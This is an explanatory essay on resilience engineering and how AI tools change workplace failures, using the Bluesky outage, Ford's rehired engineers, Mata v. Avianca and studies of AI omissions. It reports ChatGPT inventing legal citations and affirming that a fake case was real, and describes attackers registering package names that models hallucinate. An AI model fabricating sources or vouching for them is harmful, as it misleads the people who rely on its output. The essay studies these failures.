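# How Introducing AI Tools Changes the Way People Cope with Failure at Work

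## Work as an adaptive system: the basic ideas

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how people keep work going when something unplanned happens. Its researchers have studied anaesthesia, aviation, space mission control and the teams that run large websites. They describe each as an adaptive system of people, machines and rules, in which the people keep adjusting what they do because the rules and machines never quite fit the day's events. On this view, a workplace depends for its safety on both equipment and procedures and on workers who notice trouble early, improvise and recover. An AI tool that takes over or advises on some of the work can change what goes wrong, whether anyone notices, and how much skill and time people have left to fix it.

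The terms for describing those changes are easiest to learn from a real case.

### One outage, four parts

On Monday 6 April 2026, the social media service Bluesky went down intermittently for about half its users over roughly eight hours. Four days later, Calabro (2026), the engineer who had answered the first alert, published an account titled *April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem*. The account can be divided into the disturbance, how it was noticed, how it was diagnosed and how the service recovered.

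A disturbance is an event that pushes work off its normal course. For example, Bluesky had recently put a new internal program into service. The program sent fewer than three requests a second to the software that fetches posts, but some were for 15,000 to 20,000 posts at once, while a typical request is for between 1 and 50. The fetching software started a separate lookup for every post, and most lookups needed a new network connection. It capped simultaneous lookups for every type of request except this one, because a single line of code was missing. Each connection needs its own port. In Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on the Bluesky public incident write-up*, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein counted 28,232 ports on his own Linux set-up and explained that each stays unusable for about a minute after its connection closes. A few large requests in a row could therefore use up all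 the ports.

The engineers noticed the errors on Saturday 4 April, when they received an automatic alert. One error message that Calabro reproduces is timestamped late on Friday UTC, so the errors probably began before the alert.

Diagnosis, or finding the cause of the problem, took until Wednesday. Calabro first suspected the network, but the network monitoring showed nothing wrong. He saw almost at once that the ports were running out, but he couldn't tell what was using them because many parts of the software depended on the same connections and all of them were logging errors. He spent most of the weekend searching, and at one point he posted a public notice blaming an outside provider. He had seen measurements of real data loss on that provider's route, but the loss was unrelated to the outage.

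The engineers restored service on Monday, two days before the diagnosis was complete. By then the failure was perpetuating itself, because the flood of error messages slowed the software until it ran out of memory and restarted with its ports still blocked. The limit on ports applies to each local address separately, so the engineers changed the code to pick a local address at random for every connection, which made far more ports available. Calabro said the fix was "insane but did the job", and the team removed it once they had repaired the underlying fault.

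People in this trade routinely restore a system before they understand what went wrong. Hochstein (2026), in *Dear researchers*, distinguishes debugging, which aims to find the source of a fault and fix it for good, from incident response, which aims to get the system healthy again as fast as possible. Responders will undo a recent change merely because its timing fits, which would never be enough evidence for someone debugging. One of the four parts can therefore happen without another, and a tool that speeds up one may not help with the next.

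### People and machines as one unit

The alerting software did part of the work of noticing the Bluesky fault, and Calabro did the rest. Researchers study people and machines that do a piece of work together as one unit, which they call a *joint cognitive system*. The reason for studying them together is clearest in SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, the report of a 2017 workshop at which software teams took each other through anomalies they had handled. Engineers never see running software directly. They see screens, and they infer the rest from a mental model that is always incomplete and soon out of date.

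The weakness lay in how Calabro and the monitoring worked together. His lost weekend might look like slowness if considered alone, and the monitoring itself was, in his words, generally excellent. But Bluesky's engineers had built it on the assumption that every request would be small, and it did not break its figures down by the program making the requests. The evidence was in the data, but he had no screen that brought it to his attention.

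Calabro was the *front-line worker*, the person who, like a nurse or a pilot, does the work directly and encounters its failures first. He also had to bridge a *gap*, a break in the continuity of work such as lost information or a task that nobody owns. In his case, he had missed that the new program had gone live. Gaps also occur in health care. In the survey behind *Information gaps across care interfaces in home care and patient safety incidents*, home-care professionals in Finland reported missing information particularly at handovers that demanded a lot of coordination under time pressure. According to *Provider connectedness and communication patterns*, patients often assume that their care is continuous until they run into a gap.

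The random-address trick was a *local adaptation*, a change that front-line workers make to their tools or routines to keep the work going. A workaround is a local adaptation that departs from the prescribed way of using a tool or procedure. To make such changes at short notice, people need *adaptive capacity*, the ability to change how they work when conditions fall outside what anyone planned for. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) stresses that this capacity has to exist before trouble arrives. At Bluesky, it included knowing that Linux reserves a whole range of addresses for connections from a machine to itself, and being able to change live software the same day. By Woods's definition, a team that sticks to its plan is also adaptive, as long as it keeps checking whether the plan still fits and could do something else if it didn't.

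Adaptive capacity draws on *spare capacity*, which is the time, attention, staff and options that nobody has committed. Woods calls this "capacity for maneuver" in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018). The unused addresses and the hours Calabro could give to the search were both spare capacity. When demands have used up all of it, the system is saturated and risks brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance if events go beyond what the system was built for.

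The last two terms are *work as imagined*, which is the work as managers and designers describe it, and *work as done*, which is the work as people actually carry it out. Hochstein's complaint about ITIL, a framework of standard processes for running computer services, concerns the difference between them. Under ITIL the important facts about an incident are its cause and its duration, which for Bluesky would be a missing line of code and about eight hours. An organisation can count and plot these facts, but they leave out the false lead, the weekend of searching and the improvised fix, and Hochstein thinks the insight lies in those details. Woods argues that the difference never disappears because every organisation has finite resources and a changing environment, so its plans, procedures and automation cannot cover everything that will happen. People handle the rest, often out of sight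 of those who wrote the plans.

### Reliable, robust, resilient

Reliability, robustness and resilience are often used interchangeably in everyday speech, but they mean different things in this field. *Reliability* means failing rarely. *Robustness* means withstanding disturbances that someone expected and prepared for. *Resilience* means coping with disturbances that nobody expected. In *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview in the software magazine Increment, Woods describes reliability as a record from the past, which predicts the future only as long as the future resembles the past.

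In one case in the SNAFUcatchers report, a group of servers was normally reliable and a backup made it robust against the loss of one machine, but the resilience to a surprise came from the engineers. The servers became so slow to start that even trivial commands took minutes. The engineers switched to the backup server, but it soon slowed down too. A program further down the line, which processed log messages, had become erratic, and messages were piling up behind it. The main server also ran a recorder, installed for audits and incident reviews, that logged every command the engineers typed, so each command hung while the recorder waited to write its entry. The engineers thought of a downstream cause only late in the search, and the system recovered when they shut the log program down.

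Woods gives an example from the early months of COVID-19. Before the pandemic, guidelines told doctors to respond aggressively to low blood oxygen. This was a kind of robustness, a ready answer to a known problem. With the new disease, that response could be excessive, as doctors learned through an informal network they built as they went. Meanwhile, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent hospitals revised guidance several times a day, and the hospitals struggled to keep up. Woods counts the doctors' network as resilience and the stream of guidance as brittleness. He offered this interpretation in an interview and measured neither, but his example illustrates how fast change in one place can burden people elsewhere.

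A low failure rate is therefore weak evidence of resilience. If an AI tool removes a common, minor error, the failure rate will fall whether or not people can still handle rare cases.

### Where the approach came from

The field began with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Existing theories of safety could not explain how the operators had become so confused about what was happening. The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen studied how people in control rooms think, and in 1983 Erik Hollnagel and David Woods introduced the name "cognitive systems engineering" for the study of people and machines as joint systems. Resilience engineering grew out of this work in the 2000s, after NASA suffered three failures in space exploration in 1999 and lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. In *Resilience is a Verb*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as his 2018 paper, Woods,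 who advised the *Columbia* investigation, attributes those losses to systems that had grown brittle under pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper". Fourteen researchers held the first symposium in Sweden in 2004, and a founding book followed in 2006.

### The claim that practitioners create safety

*How Complex Systems Fail*, a short 1998 essay by the physician Cook, is the best-known statement of the field's central claim. In eighteen numbered points, Cook argues that hospitals, power plants and transport networks are hazardous by nature, so over the years their owners surround them with layers of defence. With these defences in place, a catastrophe happens only when several small faults combine. Small faults are always present, because removing them all would cost too much and every change brings new ones. Most dangerous combinations never lead to a catastrophe, and practitioners usually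 stop the ones that reach daily operations. Cook therefore concludes in point 17 that "people continuously create safety."

According to Cook, people mostly do this by picking a well-rehearsed routine from the ones they know, and only sometimes by inventing something. They make vulnerable parts of the work less exposed to failure, concentrate resources where they expect heavy demand, prepare ways to retreat, and arrange to detect early when performance is slipping. They do all this while also producing what the organisation exists to produce. Outsiders tend to see only the production role when all is quiet and only the defensive role after an accident.

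Two of his other points apply directly to new tools. Point 14 is that technology introduced to eliminate frequent, minor failures may create rare and much larger ones that are hard to foresee. Point 18 is that people learn the limits of safe operation by encountering failure, so they get little practice in a workplace where failures are rare.

The essay is an argument from experience and reports no data. SNAFUcatchers come closer to an estimate when they say that, without continuous effort by engineers, many internet platforms would stop working within days, most within weeks and all within a year. But this is also a judgement, made by a group of such engineers and the researchers who study them. Moreover, if a quiet month counts as proof of the workers' skill, and a bad one as proof that they lacked the means to use it, no outcome could count against the theory. The claim is easier to support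 in individual cases, where one can check whether a given adjustment stopped a given failure. At Bluesky, the engineers put in a fix that stabilised the service. But people also created danger in that case, since somebody left out the missing line, and somebody had set the memory limits so aggressively that the outage got worse.

Specialists also disagree about what to do with the claim. Nancy Leveson edited the 2006 book with Hollnagel and Woods, but in *Safety-III* (2026) she argues against Hollnagel's Safety-II, a programme of learning from how everyday work goes right, and for a design-centred approach drawn from systems theory. She credits this approach with large reductions in accidents in aviation and other industries.

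### Three kinds of AI tool

AI tools differ in how much of the noticing, diagnosing and recovering they leave to people.

Some AI tools give advice. During an outage, such a tool reads the logs and proposes a diagnosis, and a person decides what to do with it. Hochstein, writing in June 2026, found that the tools on sale to reliability engineers were sometimes right and sometimes far off, with little in the output to show how far to trust it. He therefore calls their advice "yet another signal" to weigh alongside error messages, measurements and users' complaints. People still do all of their old work, and now they also have to judge the advice.

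Other tools draft the code repair, the public notice or the note for a patient's record, and a person checks the draft and releases it. The person's remaining work is to find mistakes in a product that looks finished, without having gone through the steps of making it. Calabro's mistaken notice about the outside provider shows how hard that can be. The data loss he cited was real, so a reviewer who checked only that fact would have approved the notice.

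An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as undoing a recent change or restarting a server, while people set its limits, watch it and step in when it goes wrong. Restarting is a common remedy, but at Bluesky every restart brought the software back up with its ports still blocked, which made the outage worse. If an agent had been doing the restarting, someone would have had to notice that the restarts were doing harm, stop the agent, and then take over an outage whose earlier stages they had not followed.

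Which category a tool belongs to depends as much on how people use it as on the product itself. An engineer who approves every draft without reading it has turned a drafting tool into an agent.

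## Why a new tool changes the work instead of taking over a task

Organisations usually buy an AI tool for one task, such as writing code, inspecting a part or answering staff questions about leave. Some researchers think that the tool also changes the jobs around it, and that an organisation that plans only for that task will not expect what goes wrong. Such plans often rest on the *substitution assumption*, the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged, which these researchers call the substitution myth.

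### The argument for substitution

People seldom state the assumption outright, but it amounts to a short argument:

1. Work divides into separate tasks.
2. A machine can do one of these tasks at least as well as the person who does it now.
3. The other tasks stay as they were.
4. The organisation therefore keeps the system it had and gets better output from it.

A programmer writes code, reviews her colleagues' code and answers alerts at night. If an AI tool took over the writing and the other two tasks stayed the same, her employer could work out what the tool is worth, and justify a budget for it, by comparing its code with hers. Nobody would have to study how she handles the alerts.

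In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control, in which he and his colleagues asked which functions should go to people and which to machines. In eleven statements comparing the two, they judged people better at improvising, exercising judgement and reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and machines better at repetitive work, fast calculation and applying force smoothly. Such lists were later nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, complain that engineers have always made the comparison on the machine's terms, which makes people look like unreliable components.

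Fitts's group was more careful than some of those who borrowed the list. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and they recognised that training and maintaining people's skills might also matter when choosing between people and machines. At most, a list like theirs supports the claim that a machine can do a given task. Designers who rely on it assume that the tasks are separate, and it doesn't show what happens to the other tasks once a machine takes over one of them. Updating the entries would not solve this. AI systems now do some of the reasoning that the 1951 report assigned to people, but a designer who moves an item from one column to the other is still using the same method.

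### The objections

Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, holds that the substitution assumption wrongly describes what happens when new technology arrives. In his view, even its most sophisticated versions are still forms of Fitts's list, because they all treat people and machines as interchangeable.

He denies that the tasks are separate. When a machine gets a larger role, the people and machines around it have to cooperate differently, and new technology also tends to tie the parts of a system more closely together. The programmer's tasks also depend on each other in a more ordinary way. She learns how code behaves by writing it, and she uses that knowledge when an alert wakes her at night.

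Woods also does not accept that a machine does the same task as the person it replaces. He draws a contrast, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener, between artificial agents that are "literal minded and disconnected from the world" and people, who are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. A person may therefore do much that the job description leaves out, and a machine built to that description will not do it. Woods was writing in 2002, and "literal minded" fits language models less well than it fitted the cockpit computers of the time, but the job description still leaves out part of the work, however good the machine is.

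Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, mainly dispute the claim that automating one task leaves the others unchanged. They argue that counting who does what cannot work as a method, because the real effects of automation are qualitative. Automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They also reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses to count. Dekker later wrote that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. Bainbridge (1983) had already pointed out, in *Ironies of Automation*, that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them.

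In a 1996 study by Cook and Woods, which Hollnagel and Dekker retell, anaesthetic teams had received new equipment for monitoring patients on a heart-lung machine. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure with it, they had to set it up before every operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and called that window up on the screen. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to build it each time. The equipment had taken over some of the monitoring, but it had also created a job that its designers had not planned.

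Woods expects organisations to use up any improvement in output by asking for more work, faster work or more complex work, a tendency he calls the law of stretched systems. He also thinks the myth does harm even before a tool is in use, because developers who believe it have little reason to study how people adapt, so they find out by cumbersome trial and error.

These objections are stronger against the assumption than against the practice of dividing up work. In five pages, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* argues that designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together". A designer who takes that advice still has to decide whether the machine or the nurse will calculate the dose. Defenders of Fitts's list object that theories of cooperation offer no explicit guidance on what to automate and are hard to test against data, whereas the list captures the obvious regularity that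 people automate what machines do better.

Methods for dividing up work have moved some way towards the critics' position. According to *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues concluded that allocation is basically about exploring trade-offs between different ways of dividing the work. The 2024 paper recommends weighing job design, cooperation and trust, among other things. A designer who works this way still asks who should do what, but also asks how each answer would change everyone else's job.

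### The six-step sequence

If a tool does change the work around it, the next thing to ask is whether it does so in any regular way. Woods and Dekker (2000), in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*, proposed that it does, and called the regularity the pattern of reverberations. They had in mind "black box" technology, whose workings are hidden from its users, arriving in a workplace that is already busy. Woods's 2002 paper lists the steps roughly as follows:

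1. The technology brings new capabilities. These raise the demands on the people doing the work. They also make the work more complex, because its parts depend on each other more closely and everything moves faster.
2. Clumsy use of the technology's possibilities adds further complexity.
3. The workers adapt. They exploit the new capabilities and work around the complexities, because they are still responsible for getting the job done.
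4. Both the complexities and the adaptations are side effects that the designers neither intended nor expected.
5. Now and then a failure breaks through, because the demands are inherently hard to meet or because the adaptations are incomplete, poor or brittle.
6. The adaptations hide the complexities from designers and from later reviewers, who put the failure down to human error.

The list is less chronological than its numbering suggests. New capabilities, adaptations and failures are events that could be dated, but the designers' surprise and the reviewers' ignorance reflect what people away from the work don't know, and may last throughout.

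The evidence for the list comes from observational studies of workplaces, including many of airliner cockpits. Woods opens with a passage from a history of the 1991 Gulf War. Designers had meant much of the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify operators' tasks, but commanders used it to demand more of them. Woods removed the military references and said the passage could have come from a study of health care or air traffic management. The passage illustrates the rise in demands very well, but it does not address the later steps, such as whether operators' adaptations hid anything from reviewers.

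### A worked example: code written by AI

John Allspaw, an engineer who writes for the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, applies the sequence to current AI tools in *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (2026). He describes a hypothetical group of developers who start using AI to write code. He says he wanted to see whether he could construct plausible ways for the pattern to play out.

AI tools help developers by producing routine code, tests and whole functions from a short prompt. But the generated code has faults that are hard to spot. It may subtly misuse another program's interface, handle errors in a way that only looks right, or call on a software package that does not exist. The developer's work also shifts from writing code to reviewing it. Allspaw considers it harder to review code that one did not write, especially without a credible record of the reasoning behind it.

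So the developers adapt by working out prompts that suit their own software and collecting rules of thumb, such as never trusting the tool to change the code that controls who can log in. They write standing instructions telling the tool to check that every package it uses exists, or forbidding it to send its changes to the shared copy of the code. They soon learn to read its output with a special kind of suspicion.

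The organisation gives engineers no time for this work and barely sees it, because they do not normally post their private instructions on the company wiki. Meanwhile, everyone else has come to expect the higher output. As more code comes in for review, each piece may get less attention, and some developers begin to skim and tweak code they used to examine properly.

Eventually a fault gets through, such as a timing error that appears only under real load or a malicious package with a name very similar to a trusted one's. In Allspaw's view, the developers' rules were incomplete and brittle rather than wrong. People far from the work conclude that the developer should have caught the fault in review.

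Everything in this story could happen, but much of it depends on expectations rising. A company would interrupt the sequence there if it kept its release schedule and let developers spend the hours they saved on careful review. The tool allows this, although Woods would presumably doubt that a company would do it. Allspaw also asserts that the failure rate would be much higher without the developers' informal rules, but he offers no figures.

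He then describes the same sequence for engineers who use AI during outages and for staff who use it to draft messages to customers. The sequence fits all three cases fairly easily. That may be because it describes a general pattern, or because its steps are loose enough to fit most things. A real case should help show which, and in June 2026 the press thought it had found one.

### Ford's veteran engineers

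*Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. In 2025, the company broke the record for the most recalls by a carmaker in one year. Its executives told reporters in June 2026 that it had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to help fix its quality problems. These engineers run mandatory weekly design reviews to look for possible failures before a design reaches the factory. They also train younger staff and reprogram AI tools that had not been working well.

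In TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, says the company had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, the vice president for vehicle hardware engineering, admits that Ford had mistakenly expected a high-quality product from "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements".

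Poon's remark fits the objection that a machine does only the part of a task that somebody has written down. Design requirements describe work as imagined. An engineer who has seen several generations of a car through production also knows which parts tend to fail in ways the requirements don't cover, and a tool that has only the requirements lacks that knowledge.

The story became simpler as it spread. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an incident-database entry with a summary marked as AI-generated, says that Ford replaced experienced engineers with AI and had 94 recalls as a result. Illingworth's *The Work AI Handed Back* (2026) likewise says that Ford let go of the engineers who used to do the checking. Ford's own statements do not go that far. Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* reproduces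 a later statement that Ford added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", so some of them already worked at Ford. The specialists review designs and are not quality inspectors, despite the TTNews headline. Ford has also kept and expanded its automated inspection.

Ford's quality problems may also have another explanation. In Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*, Poon says that Ford had failed to preserve its experienced engineers' knowledge before many of them left, which limited what the AI systems could detect. If so, the departures may have caused much of the damage, and Ford might have had quality problems even without AI.

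The recovery is just as hard to attribute. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in one year in the J.D. Power Initial Quality Study, a survey of new owners. Ford (2026) mentions the roughly 300 veterans in its explanation, along with many other changes. The company had brought engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one organisation in 2023, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, involved suppliers earlier, added AI vision systems in its plants and rebuilt its software testing. The largest improvement was in infotainment, which Ford attributes to better software and which is probably not where hardware experts made the most difference. The survey also covers only the first three months of ownership. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America that summer, and Galhotra could not say when the number of recalls would start to fall.

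Ford's account would be stronger evidence if it included a comparison between vehicles whose designs the veterans reviewed and similar vehicles whose designs they did not, or a record of design faults before and after the AI tools came in. It also has almost nothing on the later steps of the sequence. Nobody describes how the engineers who stayed adapted to the tools, whether adapting hid the tools' weaknesses, or whom Ford blamed for the recalls. The case supports only the narrower conclusion that a large company expected a tool to do a task on its own and, by its executives' account, was wrong.

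### Where substitution roughly holds

The strict form of the substitution assumption, that a tool can take over a task without changing the rest of the work, is false for nearly every tool, because somebody at least has to install it and watch it. That makes it easy for critics to refute, but an organisation needs to know how much the rest of the work will change, and sometimes it will change very little.

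Rogelberg describes another example at Ford, where smartphone cameras check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line. When the system detects a bad connection, it alerts the operator, who corrects it before the part moves on. Ford uses more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants. The task is narrow, since the right way to connect a hose does not vary with the customer or the day. An operator can easily check an alert by looking at the hose. Little else depends on how the inspection happens, since the next worker on the line needs a properly connected hose but does not need to know who or what inspected it.

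Even so, the cameras are an easy test for the assumption. Ford describes them as an extra set of eyes, so they add a check without having to replace a person. Their effect on the operator also depends on how often they raise false alarms. Having to walk over to twenty hoses an hour that had nothing wrong with them would change the operator's job, but Ford does not give a false alarm rate.

The effect is more mixed when a tool takes over most of a task and leaves the rest. Illingworth cites IBM's claim that its AskHR system answers 94% of employees' questions without passing them to a person. If the answers are right, the system has replaced people for a large part of the task. The other 6% are complicated cases that need human judgement. If the proportion of hard cases was the same before, an adviser who used to get six hard questions in every hundred now gets only hard ones. She may prefer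 that, but it is a different job, and the employer would need to staff it and train for it differently.

Counting what a tool does can also mislead an employer about whether it has replaced anyone. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. According to Illingworth, the bank was meanwhile offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It later reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been flawed. The overtime sheets would have been a better guide than the bot's figures, because they recorded how much extra time staff were working.

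### Could the six steps turn out to be false?

Woods says that a claim about what a new technology will do is a hypothesis, and that such hypotheses are often quite wrong. The six-step sequence should be held to the same standard, but it is difficult to refute as it stands. In the sequence, failures break through "occasionally", with no rate or deadline given. A long period without such failures would not count against it, or against Cook's claim that people create safety.

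Woods writes that people notice his laws of cognitive work through the consequences when designers break them. Researchers who work backwards from bad outcomes will find plenty of new tools, added complexity and improvised fixes. To know whether these lead to failure, they would also have to study new tools that caused no trouble in similar workplaces, which fewer people investigate.

Several parts of the sequence can nevertheless be turned into predictions that might fail:

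- **Demands rise.** If a tool saves a team five hours a week, those hours should have filled with new work a year later. A team that still had them free would count against the prediction.
- **Workers adapt out of sight.** An observer who sits with the workers should find unofficial rules and fixes that their managers cannot describe. A careful observer who found none, or found that the managers knew them all, would have evidence against it.
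- **The adaptations prevent failures.** Errors should increase when workers lose their adaptations, for instance when a company replaces every developer's private instructions with one standard set. If errors stayed level, the private instructions were probably doing less than Allspaw supposes.
- **Reviewers blame people.** Incident reports should cite individual error more often than complexities that the tool introduced. Anyone with access to a company's reports could count.

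Passing these tests separately would not establish a sequence, because each step is supposed to cause the next. Evidence of a sequence would be, for example, that the teams whose workload rose most after the tool arrived also relied most on improvised fixes, and that more failures later got past those teams.

The most informative test would compare tools that are black boxes to different degrees. Woods and Dekker wrote about black-box technology, so the pattern they describe should be strong for an AI that writes code throughout a large program and weak or absent for a camera that checks hoses. Researchers would have to classify the tools before they knew the results, because otherwise they could explain away any tool that caused no trouble by deciding afterwards that it was not much of a black box.

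## How AI tools change the failures that occur

Woods and Dekker expect failures to break through after a new tool arrives, but their sequence does not specify which ones. A tool can remove a failure, add one that did not exist before, or move one to another part of the work. An airliner's autopilot can hold an altitude for hours, which removes some errors caused by pilot fatigue. But if the pilot types in the wrong altitude, the autopilot will hold it just as steadily, so the mistake has moved from the controls to the keypad. Two automated systems can also work against each other, giving the crew a problem that could not have arisen in an aircraft without them.

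The US aviation regulator's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (FAA, 2025) predicts that new automation could reduce risks further but also introduce new ones, from very complex systems and changes to pilots' tasks. Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, analysed 496 reports of automation-related trouble that pilots sent to NASA's incident database between 2017 and 2024. The problems included breaches of altitude limits, unstable approaches to landing, terrain warnings and errors in programming the flight computer. Accident rates were falling, and pilots mostly thought well of automation. The reports can't show how common the problems were, because pilots choose what to report.

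People have had years of practice with the old failures and may not recognise the new ones.

### Fluent output that is wrong

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, and likely text can be false. A fluent error is a false statement with the tone, vocabulary and layout of a correct one.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit by an airline passenger injured by a serving cart. In March 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for his research. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge ordered Schwartz's side to produce them. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. His side then filed ChatGPT's output as the text of the decisions, some of it under the names of real judges. The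 judge called the legal analysis in one of them gibberish, and in June 2023 he imposed a $5,000 fine.

Lawyers made mistakes with citations long before ChatGPT. They missed relevant cases, misread them or relied on decisions that a higher court had overturned. But a full citation, with its court, volume and page number, was fairly good evidence that somebody had found the case in a law report. That changed because ChatGPT could produce a full citation when nobody had found the case.

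One remedy is to have the tool retrieve real documents before it answers. Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested the 2024 versions of legal research products that work this way. The products still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Some of those answers cited a real case for something it did not hold. Retrieval had therefore removed some of the failures and changed others into a kind that is harder to detect, since a lawyer has to read the cited case rather than just check that it exists.

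### Omissions

An omission is a failure to report something the person relying on the output needed to know. That person can look up an invented case, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to check.

AI scribes turn a recorded consultation into a draft note for the patient's record. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians compared AI-written notes with the transcripts behind them. They found invented material in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and judged that the notes had left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. They classed 44% of the inventions as major, meaning that they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with about 17% of the omissions. But there were so many more omissions that they made up most of the major errors, with 286 compared with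 84 inventions.

These figures come from eighteen experimental set-ups, some of which worked much better than others, so they do not measure how often any AI scribe used in a clinic makes errors. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe. With better prompts, the researchers brought major errors below the rates earlier studies had reported for notes written by people.

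A scribe must leave things out when it summarises, and clinicians can disagree about what mattered. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested a clearer case, in which the missing item was life-threatening and the model had shown that it could report it. Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans by combining eight lung nodules with eight critical findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung under pressure that can kill within minutes. Shin gave each description to four models under three different instructions. The open instruction was to report all clinically significant findings. The focused one was to work up the nodule in detail, as a busy doctor might request. The strict one was to report only the nodule.

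With the open instruction, the models reported the critical finding almost every time. With the focused instruction, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. With the strict instruction, none of them reported it. Most of the answers were otherwise good, and the four models completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases, so an employer who tested them only on nodules would have missed these omissions.

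Shin repeated part of the experiment with three larger models on 24 of the descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the critical finding in at most 9% of cases under either narrow instruction, and GPT-5 never reported it, although only nine of its focused answers could be compared. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases. It still reported the finding in 96% of cases when Shin forbade it to mention other findings and told it that mentioning them would count as failing the task. The omission therefore varies between models, and a buyer cannot predict it from a model's size or general ability.

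The same thing happened with images. Shin pasted a small star or a faint disc onto chest pictures and asked the first four models to count the ribs. The two OpenAI models never mentioned the star, and the two Anthropic models mentioned it about half the time. When Shin asked the models to describe everything visible, they reported the star in 79% to 96% of the pictures.

One could object that the models were only following instructions. Shin responds that people in the equivalent experiments also miss things because of their instructions. This response fails for the strict condition, where silence is what the user asked for. It is more convincing for the focused condition, because a doctor who asks about a nodule would still want to know about a collapsed lung.

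The exact rates are less reliable than the pattern, because this is a preprint by a single author, the scenarios were artificial, and two language models did the scoring. A second scoring of the same answers put GPT-4o's omission rate at 80% instead of 92%. When Shin asked a single question about the nodule, the answers were very short and almost never included the critical finding. With three questions, Haiku gave longer answers and reported the finding in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still never reported it. Some of the omissions may therefore come from the brevity of the answers, which a user can change, but others do not.

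### The same error for many users

AI tools can cause common-source errors, which reach many users at once because they rely on the same tool. Ten programmers who use the same model may get the same mistake on the same day, whereas the mistakes they make themselves tend to differ.

The invented software packages in Allspaw's example fit this pattern. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama, Sakib and colleagues (2025) had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples. About 5% of the packages in the commercial models' code did not exist, compared with about 22% for openly available models. The researchers then took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, which would rarely happen if the names were random.

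Because the invented package names recur, an attacker can find them and register harmful packages under them. In late 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that several models generated instructions to install a package called "huggingface-cli", although no package existed under that name. He registered an empty one and counted more than 30,000 downloads in about three months, though automatic scanners may account for some of them. Developers at Alibaba had copied the faulty install command into the public instructions for one of their projects.

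The case also shows a weakness in one of the developers' private rules from Allspaw's example, which was to check that every package exists. The rule works until somebody registers the invented name, because the package then exists and passes the check.

Errors that share a source are also harder to deal with. An organisation can correct one mistake a day for a month with the staff it has, but thirty on the same morning may use up all its spare capacity. A second opinion doesn't help much if the colleague who gives it consults the same model. Other widely shared services can also fail for many users at once, as Amazon's cloud did in October 2025, so the problem is not specific to AI.

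### The right action for the wrong situation

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener warned against handing decisions to literal-minded machines. In the slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) explains that the danger comes from a system that cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Its action would be right if the model were correct, so a programmer who checked the code afterwards might find that every step had worked as intended.

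On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi followed its programmed response to a minor collision of that type, which was to pull over to avoid blocking traffic. The woman was still underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet before it stopped again.

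Pulling over is a sensible rule, and the taxi followed it correctly. The mistake was in the classification, and none of the later steps could reveal it because they all used the classification without checking it.

Wiener also warned about machines that can learn, and this part of his warning fits today's AI better. He thought a machine that could not learn would be literal-minded, but one that could learn would not be obliged to decide as we would have, or in a way we could accept. A language model can interpret an instruction loosely and sensibly but still be wrong about which server is live or which patient a note concerns.

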